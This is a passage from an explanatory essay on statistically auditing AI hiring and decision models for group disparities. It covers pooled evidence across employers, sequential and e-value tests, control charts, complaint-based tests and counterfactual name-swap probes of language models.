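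Operators can ask for this in their contracts. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, advises employers to require selection rates by position and group. She also suggests advancing a small random sample of the people the model would reject, to see how they perform. Our employer would learn little from two such people a year, but 50 employers pooling their results would have data on 100, which could begin to provide the missing evidence about good candidates the model turns away.

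### Who holds the data

The provider often has the scores, while the employer has the applicants' race and sex. At pymetrics, employers decided whether the company could collect demographic data, and race was missing for about 60% of applicants. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), which examined Eightfold's matching tool, relied on demographic data from customers or applicants. If employers that withhold such data differ from those that share it, even a large pool can give misleading results.

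Contracts can also stop a provider from combining records. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in California, the plaintiffs asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers. The court refused in May 2026 because the contract says that each customer owns its data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). It also refused to make Workday release its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, which made the data privileged. A provider may therefore prefer not to share evidence that would help its customers, because sharing it could weaken the privilege.

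Employers have their own reasons for secrecy, since competitors may want to know their selection rates and a claimant's lawyer may use a recorded disparity against them. An independent auditor could collect the figures and publish only the average gap and how much it varies among employers.

Sharing totals instead of individual records doesn't fully protect applicants in very small groups. Anyone who sees a pool's totals before and after an employer leaves can subtract one from the other to recover that employer's figures. Khodak and colleagues leave privacy to future work. Each employer could add random noise to its counts before sharing them. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 invitations would raise the standard error of our employer's rate for group B from 9.1 to about 10.2 points, a small increase that would matter even less in a pool of 50.

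Finally, operators have to define groups the same way. The health system studied by Wastvedt and colleagues had recorded 48 answers to its ethnicity question, which the researchers combined with race into five categories. They counted 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients as Asian because there were too few to analyse separately. A hospital that had kept only those five categories could not contribute to a pooled study of Pacific Islanders, even if 50 hospitals together had enough such patients. Operators should therefore keep the detailed answers and merge categories only for a particular analysis.

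## Can a disparity be caught as cases arrive one by one?

An employer that can't pool its evidence with others could still check its own after every decision and act as soon as that evidence is strong enough. This requires a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, because each repeat of an ordinary significance test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a sequential test, our employer would usually catch an extreme disparity within months, but the 15-point gap would take about two years.

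### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If the employer repeats a 5% test as applications come in and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives this chance for evenly spaced tests, and the stricter significance level for each test that keeps the overall chance at 5%.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level | Level needed at each look |
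|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

An employer that tested every month would reach 20 looks in under two years. The chance of a false alarm is 37% after 100 looks, a figure that *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also gives, and a false alarm is certain with unlimited looks.

The stricter levels work, but the employer has to fix the number of looks in advance. They can also change whether a result counts as significant. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. The p-value is about 4%, which is significant for a single test. With five planned looks it would have needed to be below 1.6%, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

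*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes between two guarantees. A monitor may have a high probability of being right at each individual step, or of being right at every step of a run. An employer that might act at any moment needs the second guarantee.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses and updates the comparison after each case. Suppose our employer knows from long experience that the model invites 60% of group A, and wants to know whether the model also invites 60% of group B or only 45%.

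The employer divides the probability of group B's results if its invitation rate is 45% by their probability if the model is fair and the rate is 60%. This ratio starts at 1. Each refusal of someone from group B multiplies it by 55/40, or 1.375, and each invitation multiplies it by 45/60, or 0.75. Wald's formulas give the thresholds for a false alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%. The employer flags the model when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16, and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

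This takes about 42 group B cases on average if the true rate is 45%, and about 30 if the model is fair. A single one-sided test with the same error rates always takes 67. The averages are lower because testing stops early in runs where the answer is clear.

### Betting against equal treatment

The employer can treat the same ratio as a bet, staking an imaginary dollar against the hypothesis that the model invites 60% of group B. Every refusal multiplies the stake by 1.375 and every invitation multiplies it by 0.75. If the model is fair, the average multiplier is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 1.375 = 1, so the employer can't expect to gain.

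A gambler with no advantage has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts and whenever the gambler stops. The employer can therefore check the running stake, called an e-value, after every applicant and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%.

This year the model invited 13 of group B's 30 applicants and refused 17. The stake ends the year at 0.75¹³ × 1.375¹⁷, or about $5.30. That isn't enough for an alarm, but the employer carries the stake into next year.

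*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) explains that e-values from separate studies can be combined by multiplying them. This remains valid even if someone started the second study because the first looked promising. If another employer's stake against equal treatment stood at $4, multiplying it by ours would give about $21, enough to raise an alarm about the two employers together.

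Turner and colleagues reanalysed SWEPIS, a clinical trial that its organisers stopped early because of harm. The trial's p-value assumed a fixed number of patients, so it became hard to interpret once the trial departed from its plan. An e-value would have given enough evidence to stop after the same number of harmful events, and the change of plan would not have made it hard to interpret.

### How fast the stake grows

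Because the stake multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and the average change in the logarithm per case is the growth rate:

growth rate = r × ln(q/0.60) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/0.40)

Here r is group B's true rate and q is the rate the employer bets on. If both are 45%, the growth rate is 0.45 × ln 0.75 + 0.55 × ln 1.375, or 0.0457. The alarm sounds when the logarithm of the stake reaches ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 3.00 / 0.0457 = 66 cases, a little over two years of group B's applicants. If both are 20%, the growth rate is 0.335 and the alarm takes about nine cases, less than four months. The exact averages are slightly higher, about 69 and 10, because the last case usually takes the stake past $20.

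| Rate the employer bets on | True rate | Typical change in the stake per case | Average cases to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | +5% | 66 |
| 20% | 20% | +40% | 9 |
| 45% | 20% | +22% | 15 |
| 20% | 45% | −11% | Often no alarm at all |

The time to an alarm varies widely around these averages. With a true rate of 45%, the alarm comes within one year 21% of the time, within two years 56% and within three years 76%. With a true rate of 20% and a bet on 20%, it comes within one year 98% of the time.

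Betting on 45% when it is the true rate gives the fastest possible growth, and Turner and colleagues note that this also minimises the expected number of cases before an alarm. No other bet can bring that average much below 66. Sequential testing lets the employer stop sooner when the cases happen to be clear, but it doesn't get more information from each applicant. Being able to stop at any time also makes an alarm less likely by a given point. After 67 cases, the bet would have raised one about 62% of the time, compared with 80% for a single test planned for exactly that number.

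### When the gap or the comparison rate is unknown

A bet on a large disparity loses money if the actual disparity is moderate, as the last row of the table shows, while a more cautious bet still makes money if the disparity is worse than expected. The employer can hedge by putting 50 cents on each bet. At worst, one of them then has to grow 40-fold to reach $20 on its own, which takes about 81 cases if the true rate is 45% and 11 if it is 20%.

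Another option is to base each bet on the rates seen so far. The starting assumptions then affect only the speed of the test, not its false alarm rate. In simulations by Turner and colleagues, tests that updated the bets this way needed about as many cases on average as an analyst would plan for with Fisher's exact test. Tests with bets based on the correct size of the gap needed considerably fewer.

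The employer may not know group A's rate either. For this case, Turner and colleagues group the applicants into blocks and compare each group's results with a weighted average of the two rates. With 17 applicants from group A and three from group B in each block, the alarm would take about 77 group B cases instead of 66, even if the employer guessed both rates correctly. If each block had one applicant from each group, it would take about 132, because most of group A's applicants would go unused.

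The employer can also estimate the size of the gap with the confidence intervals in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022), which remain valid however often the employer checks them.

### Experiments with sequential audits

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues developed a bet that doesn't require knowing either group's rate. The auditor takes one decision from each group and might bet 29% of the stake that the model favoured group A's applicant. If it did, the stake rises by 29%. If it favoured group B's, the stake falls by 29%, and if it treated both alike, the stake stays the same. Under a fair model, wins and losses are equally likely. The method adjusts the fraction and direction of the bet after every pair.

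Even with the best fixed fraction, our employer would need about 134 pairs, or four and a half years. Chugg and colleagues also allow the auditor to compare averages from batches of unequal size, which would make better use of group A. As with an ordinary test, small gaps take much longer to detect, and halving the gap more than quadruples the expected wait.

They tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data, and compared it with an ordinary test repeated after every batch. Without a correction, the repeated test occasionally detected a disparity faster, but only with a false alarm rate of about 50% or more. A correction that halved the significance level after every batch made the repeated test slower than betting in almost every comparison.

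Another experiment used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting method's false alarm rate stayed below the stated limit, while even the corrected test's rate sometimes exceeded 10%. Betting is guaranteed to stay below its limit even if the model and the population both change, as long as the groups' expected rates stay equal at each step. It is not guaranteed to raise an alarm if a gap opens and then closes again.

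The auditor's cases also don't have to be a random sample. In the insurance experiment, Chugg and colleagues over-sampled some regions and weighted each case to compensate, so that someone half as likely to be in the sample counted double. The auditor has to know each person's chance of being sampled, or at least the most that an estimate of it could be off. Alarms took longer than with a random sample but still came sooner than with the corrected ordinary test.

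An auditor who runs out of cases may draw a random number between 0 and 1 and flag the model if the stake is at least 20 times that number. With a stake of $5.30, the model would have a 27% chance of being flagged. This is statistically valid if the auditor does it only once, but it would be hard to defend in practice because two employers with identical records could receive opposite verdicts.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested models that predict income, using Wald's limits of 16 and 0.21 and allowing a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women. A 17-point gap took about 200 queries to detect. A nine-point gap took about 2,400, and between a quarter and a third of those audits had no verdict after 4,000. For gaps of about eight points in true positive rates, 70% to 80% of audits were inconclusive.

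A tester who can query the model can manage those numbers, but our employer would take 12 years to make 2,400 decisions. The limits' error rates are also no longer exact when the test includes a tolerance, and one model that met the standard failed two of its 20 audits. With access to the model's raw scores, the audit needed about 700 queries instead of 2,400, but it then measured a gap in scores, which isn't quite the same as a gap in decisions.

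### Watching many groups or employers at once

If an employer places a separate bet for each of ten groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the alarm level from $20 to $200. A group with a true rate of 45% would then need about 116 cases to set off the alarm, instead of 66.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this with two other ways of combining the stakes. Averaging them works about as well as Bonferroni when only one group has a problem, and better when several do. Multiplying them is much faster when most groups have a problem, because the growth rates add together. If all 50 employers that use the same model had our employer's 15-point gap, the product of their stakes would reach $20 after about 66 group B cases in total, which they would together see in just over two weeks.

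If only half of the employers had the gap, the losses from the fair ones would almost exactly cancel the gains from the others, and the product would hardly grow. Bharti and colleagues therefore put half the money on the average and half on the product. When only a few of 250 simulated data streams had a problem, the product alone raised no alarm within 1,000 steps, while the combined bet was nearly as fast as Bonferroni. When three-quarters had a problem, both raised an alarm within about 50 steps, sooner than the other methods.

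They found the same pattern with a medical image model tested on ten types of image. The original model's predictions were biased for eight of the ten types, and the product and the combined bet were fastest. After they corrected the model for every type except colon endoscopy, the average and Bonferroni were fastest, with the combined bet close behind.

Multiplying also requires independent streams, so it suits separate employers better than overlapping groups such as "women" and "women over 60". An alarm from the combined stakes shows only that there is a gap somewhere, so the provider would still have to find out which employers have it.

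### Control charts for changes over time

A simple bet can take longer to detect a problem that starts after a long period of fair treatment. If the model is fair for two years, the stake will typically fall to about seven cents. It then has to grow 300-fold to reach $20, which takes about 125 cases, or more than four years.

A control chart avoids this by never letting the stake fall below its starting value. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") version adds up the logarithms of the multipliers and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Every reset is a new chance of a false alarm, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds, and a chart that runs long enough will eventually flag any model. Users therefore compare the average time between false alarms with the average delay in detecting a real change.

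| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if group B's rate drops to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 77 cases (2.6 years) | 22 cases (9 months) |
| $20 | 480 cases (16 years) | 50 cases (20 months) |

The lower level makes sense if an alarm only leads to someone rereading applications for a day.

These figures assume that the employer knows the normal rate. Roy and colleagues used CUSUM charts to track gaps in error rates among artificial patients. They found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random set of patients they had generated than on the disease, and that an alarm level that worked for one set did not work for another. An employer should therefore be wary of a level that a provider has tuned on someone else's records.

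### What vaccine monitoring has learned about small counts

Public health agencies have years of experience with sequential tests for rare events. Wald's test requires a specific alternative hypothesis, such as twice the normal rate of a side effect, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. Since nobody knows a new vaccine's risk in advance, many programmes use a variant called MaxSPRT. Each time the data are checked, MaxSPRT finds the increase in risk that fits them best and compares the strength of the evidence for that increase with a limit calculated beforehand, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*.

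When there are few events, correcting one record can change whether a test raises an alarm. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which, by chance alone, a third of the events would be expected in the 28 days after vaccination and the rest in the following eight weeks. If all four recorded events fall in the first 28 days, the probability of that happening by chance is 1.2%, which is low enough for an alarm. If someone later finds that one of the events belonged to the later period, the relevant probability becomes that of three or more events falling in the first 28 days, which is 11%.

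Their solution is to decide in advance how many events might later move or disappear, and to set alarm limits that hold even if that many do. Our employer has a similar problem when it corrects its records, because changing one refusal to an invitation would cut this year's stake from $5.30 to $2.90. Silva and Maro also note that, for a fixed false alarm rate, power is lowest when an analyst tests after every event. An employer that needs a result only once a quarter may do better with a few planned tests.

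Changes in background rates can look like an effect of a vaccine. When US researchers tested their monitoring system on past data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had changed considerably over time, probably because data collection had improved.

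The employer faces the same risk if it treats group A's 60% as fixed. If a weak hiring season lowers the true rate to 55% for both groups, the bet against 60% has an advantage even though the model is fair, and the chance of a false alarm within three years rises from about 3% to 15%. Comparing applicants from both groups in the same weeks, as Chugg and colleagues do, removes this problem unless the season affects the groups differently, for example if most of group B's applicants in September are new graduates.

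Clinical monitoring can adjust for such differences. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) studied a system that uses a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*. Risk adjustment replaces the single normal rate with an expected risk for each patient, so a death after a low-risk operation counts for more than a death after a high-risk one. In the employer's case, refusing someone with a 90% expected chance of an interview would count for more than refusing someone with a 20% chance. But if the expected chances come from biased past decisions, the adjustment will hide the bias.

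An alarm also needs a follow-up. Two-thirds of the 18 vaccine studies in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* only screened for signals, without reporting a more rigorous study of the ones found.

### Testing from complaints alone

Outsiders rarely see every decision, but they may see complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group files more reports of harm than expected from its share of the population. The test requires knowing that share, but not how many people were harmed or how many of them reported it.

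The result depends on an assumption about how readily the group reports harm. Suppose a group files reports at 1.75 times its share of the population. If its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most 1.25 times the average, its members suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times as often as the average person. If the group's ratio is higher than that, this conclusion no longer follows.

Dai and colleagues applied a betting test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test compared 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, and people monitoring the reports as they arrived might not have.

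They also simulated reports from 183,000 people whom three large US mortgage lenders had refused, to find groups whose financially healthy members were refused unusually often. The betting test took 400 to 640 reports on average with the lowest threshold, depending on who complained, and about 4,600 to 16,400 with the highest. When people with weaker finances complained more, alarms came sooner but usually pointed to less severely harmed groups. In one setting, a faster approximate test flagged groups whose average risk was only 5% above normal.

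For our employer, complaints would be a slow source of evidence. Group B makes up 15% of applicants and, in an average year, about 20% of refusals. Even if everyone were equally likely to complain, the best betting strategy would need about 400 complaints to detect the difference, and the employer refuses only about 85 people a year. Complaints that the provider collects from all its customers could be more useful, especially for detecting a rare but severe failure that affects one group almost exclusively.

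### When the model changes before the evidence is in

If a provider updates its model every year, the employer sees about 30 group B cases per version. With a 15-point gap, the bet would detect the disparity in only about one version in five before the next version arrived.

The employer could carry the stake over to the new version. An alarm would then be valid evidence that the groups had not received equal treatment throughout, but most of that evidence might come from the old version. To draw a conclusion about the new version alone, the employer has to start a second stake at $1. It should keep both stakes and record the date of every update, including changes to its own instructions and cut-off.

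Error rates take even longer to measure, because the employer may need six months to learn whether someone it hired is good at the job. By then, the provider may have changed the model. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes a partial remedy for late data. The researchers ran their tests monthly and reduced the expected number of events to match the share normally recorded by then. An employer could make the same adjustment for people it hired, but not for those it turned away.

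### Who reads the flagged cases

An alarm is useful only if someone has time to investigate it, for example with a comparative file review. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) studied limited review capacity in a simulation. The language model GPT-4o-mini allocated scarce hospital beds to invented disaster patients. The patients came in pairs with the same medical needs and one difference, such as nationality or religion. A pair counted as biased if the two patients got different outcomes.

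Separate copies of the model assessed patients, allocated beds and audited the decisions. The auditor missed 18% of biased outcomes when it could review every case, and 44% when it could review only one case per turn. It recognised bias about equally well in the cases it reviewed under both conditions, but with the limit it reviewed only 66% of the biased cases instead of all of them.

Arslan then reordered the queue so that the auditor first reviewed refusals and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic. With the same capacity, it now reviewed 92% of the biased cases. The share it caught rose from 56% to 79%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The original comparison of auditors included only 70 biased pairs, all from one model, so the exact percentages may not apply to real reviewers.

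Self-review worked much worse than separate auditing. When a single copy of the model made a decision and audited it in the same step, it flagged well under 1% of decisions for any of the five rules in the simulation. Separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule.

The employer's recruiter could use a similar order, starting with well-qualified people from group B whom the model refused. But estimating the gap from these cases would make the model look worse than it is. The employer should calculate the e-value from all decisions, or reserve part of the recruiter's time for reviewing a random sample.

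## What can be learned by changing a person's details and rerunning the model?

An employer can run a counterfactual probe without waiting for new people to apply. It takes a CV it already has, gives the model one version with a name typical of group A and another with a name typical of group B, and compares the answers. Using one year's 200 CVs, the employer would usually detect a five-point reaction to the name. Using its ordinary records, it would detect a gap of that size in only 8% of years. But a probe measures only how the model responds to the details the tester changes, so a model can pass it and still produce a large disparity.

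### From job applications to prompts

Researchers first used this design to test people. Social scientists and government agencies have run such experiments on hiring and housing for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024). For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with names typical of White people received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black people, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

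A recruiter might notice two identical CVs under different names. But a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so a tester can submit the same CV twice, changing only the name.

### Why pairs need fewer cases

Much of the noise in the employer's records comes from differences between applicants. In a probe, both versions of a CV have the same experience and qualifications, so these differences cancel out. The evidence about the gap comes from the discordant pairs, in which the model invites one version and rejects the other.

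Let b be the share of pairs in which the model invites only the group A version, and c the share in which it invites only the group B version. The gap is b − c. The number of pairs needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is:

n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

If b is 6% and c is 1%, the gap is five points and the test needs about 217 pairs, or 434 runs of the model. Detecting the same gap between two separate groups of people, with rates of 60% and 55%, takes about 1,530 people in each group.

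| Invited only as group A | Invited only as group B | Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 217 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 780 |
| 17% | 2% | 15 points | 64 |

The advantage shrinks when the model often changes its answer in both directions. Even in the third row, though, pairing needs about half as many runs as comparing separate groups needs people.

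Suppose the employer runs all 200 CVs under both kinds of name. The model invites both versions of 108 CVs, only the group A version of 12, only the group B version of 2, and neither version of 78. McNemar's test uses only the 14 pairs whose answers differ. Its p-value is the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2, which is 1.3%, so the result is significant. An analyst who forgot the pairing would compare 120 invitations out of 200 with 110 out of 200 and get a p-value of 31%.

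### Two early audits of language models

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or offer someone a job. A language model wrote 96 scenarios, and the researchers kept the 70 that were sound. They filled each with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which produced 9,450 prompts.

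Researchers testing Claude 2.0 recorded the probability it gave to "yes", because this can change even when the answer doesn't. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races over White men, and it disfavoured people older than 60. When the researchers used names to signal race and gender instead of stating them, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics removed most of the differences.

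Gaebler and colleagues started from real cases, as an operator would. They obtained applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including CVs and interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and had eight language models score every version from 1 to 5. On average, the models scored female versions moderately higher than male ones. They generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than White ones.

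They also compared one model's scores for the original applicants, without changing any details. The direction of the racial gap depended on the cut-off score, and the estimates were imprecise even with 801 people. This comparison also could not distinguish bias from differences in qualifications, so the researchers needed the altered versions.

### Results for newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. Only the oldest model, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names.

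| Model | Year released | Gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.1 points in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 0.6 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | Not statistically significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. By the formula above, detecting this gap with 80% power would have required about 1,000 pairs. Detecting Llama's larger gap would have required about 1,300, because Llama gave the two candidates different answers in 15% of pairs, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

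More recent models have shown smaller effects in simple tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no significant difference in any of 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage after correcting for multiple comparisons. The audit also added artificial disparities to its triage rankings to check that it could find them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less.

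Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models on invented patients in pain. They compared patients of seven other combinations of race and sex with a White man who had the same symptoms. Across 1,386 comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons. On 0-to-10 pain ratings, they could rule out average differences of one point. The evidence on opioids was weaker because their initial study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

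The choice of model mattered much more. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in between 6% and 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital should therefore check which configuration it has, as well as whether that configuration reacts to race.

### When the model contradicts itself

A model can give two different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs of answers will differ even if the name has no effect. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running 16 invented medical cases up to ten times each without changing anything. For the main model, two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate varied by question, from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a question for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate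 ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so an auditor who reports only how often answers change can mistake this instability for bias. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, while rerunning the original description changed 5 of 24. The researchers later disqualified some of these comparisons because they had reissued one prompt with extra wording.

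The opposite mistake is also possible, because a real effect barely changes the total number of flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision on a single case:

expected flip rate = average disagreement between identical runs + (difference in probability)²

Suppose the model invites a borderline applicant 60% of the time under a group A name and 50% under a group B name. Two runs with the same name disagree 48% of the time for group A and 50% for group B, an average of 49%. Two runs with different names disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point gap in invitation rates therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one point, which is easy to miss. But 30% of the different-name pairs favour group A and 20% favour group B, and McNemar's test can detect this imbalance with enough cases. Auditors should therefore count how many disagreements favour each group, as well as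 the total.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the likeliest next word, reduces this instability. It removed all disagreement for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but another model on a company's servers still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. A test at temperature zero can mislead if the employer uses a higher setting. A name change that lowers the chance of an invitation from 52% to 48% at the employer's setting would turn a certain invitation into a certain refusal at temperature zero, while one that lowers it from 95% to 80% would appear to have no effect.

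### Harmless edits as a comparison

Models may also react to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates.

They then repeated the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues on two Llama models. Some demographic labels had large effects, but none of the 14 comparisons showed an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. This casts doubt on audits without such a comparison, but it doesn't overturn the original result, which was for a different model. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which would make a real demographic effect harder to distinguish from the effect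 of the paraphrase.

Comparing the effect of changing a person's details with the effect of paraphrasing the text can reveal bias when it is consistent. In one test, researchers swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked the model Qwen3-32B for each person's profession. The swap changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but the model's underlying scores shifted clearly towards "nurse" for women and "professor" for men.

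Changing a person's details by computer can introduce unintended differences. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) checked 9,450 prompts, arranged in groups of five that were supposed to differ only in the person's race. In 91% of the groups, the prompts still differed after the race term was removed. An employer should compare the two versions of each CV automatically and reject any pair with an unplanned difference.

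### A thousand runs of one CV

Since running a model is cheap, a tester may take a few CVs and run each one hundreds of times. The tester gets a precise estimate for those CVs but learns little about how the model treats other people. Counting the repeated runs as separate cases is called false replication.

The design effect shows how much information the repetition wastes:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

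Here k is the number of paired runs per CV, and ρ is the correlation between the results of different runs of the same CV. ρ is high if the name matters a lot for some CVs and little for others. Dividing the total number of paired runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of separate CVs that would be equally informative.

With ten CVs, 100 paired runs of each and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 1,000 paired runs therefore give about as much information as one paired run on each of 20 separate CVs.

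| How the tester gets 1,000 paired runs | Effective sample size if ρ is 0.1 | Effective sample size if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CV, 1,000 times | 10 | 2 |
| 10 CVs, 100 times each | 92 | 20 |
| 200 CVs, 5 times each | 714 | 333 |
| 1,000 CVs, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A tester who ignored the repetition in the example with ten CVs would calculate a standard error about seven times too small. Even if the name had no average effect across CVs in general, the tester would find a significant effect at the 5% level about 78% of the time.

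*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) shows that a large number of results can come from only a few cases. The audit collected 19,800 classifications from 11 models by repeating 15 pairs of emergency calls with different framings in two languages. Six of the pairs, all describing violence in progress, showed almost no bias in any model. The other nine produced all of the measured spread. With a different mix of calls, the average bias could have been much higher or lower.

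The usual remedy is to treat each original case as one unit in the analysis. Gaebler and colleagues did this for their 801 applications, even though each model judged more than 6,400 versions of them. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 jobs, so they checked their results by treating each job as a unit. Their main conclusions did not change, because they had many jobs and few pairs for each.

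### What a name signals

A name can suggest a person's social class, age or country of birth as well as their race. If a model responds badly to one name, the reason may be unrelated to the group that name is supposed to represent.

Using more CVs doesn't solve this problem if the names stay the same. Suppose individual names typically raise or lower the invitation rate by three points for reasons unrelated to group. With one name per group, these effects alone would produce a gap of five points or more about a quarter of the time, however many CVs the tester used. With 20 names per group, they would almost never produce a gap that large.

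Gaebler and colleagues used 20 names for each combination of race and gender. They also asked the models to identify each invented applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a tester could mistake a model's failure to detect race or gender for fair treatment. But even a long list of names can't fully separate race from class if the names in one group tend to suggest poorer families. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* acknowledges that its design has this limitation.

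Conclusions can change with how a test signals the user's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American English. Different lists of names changed the answers in nearly identical ways, with a correlation of 0.99. The effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of other signals. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users under some signals and disfavour them under others.

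An employer should therefore test the signals that its model will receive. Names and past employers matter for CVs, while dialect matters more for recorded interviews.

### Can a tester change race alone?

In 2019, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a more basic objection to paired tests, which seem to treat race as a separate trait that a tester can switch while keeping the rest of the person the same. She argued that race is partly made up of social facts, such as where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. If so, a Black applicant with a White applicant's exact history is not simply the same person with a different race, and the "effect of race alone" may have no clear meaning.

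Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a statistical argument. A tester can signal gender by changing a pronoun, a name or an explicit label, but each edit also changes other features of the text. Since the edits can have different effects, there is no single effect of gender for the test to measure.

I find no way around this objection for anyone who wants to measure the effect of race in general.

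A probe can still support a narrower claim about how one edit affects one model. If the model invites 12 applicants only when they have group A names and 2 only when they have group B names, the name is affecting its decisions, and an employer has no good reason to let that happen. The objection has more force when a probe finds no effect, because a model unaffected by names may still respond to a school, a neighbourhood or a way of writing. The employer should then report that it found no reaction to names, not that race has no effect.

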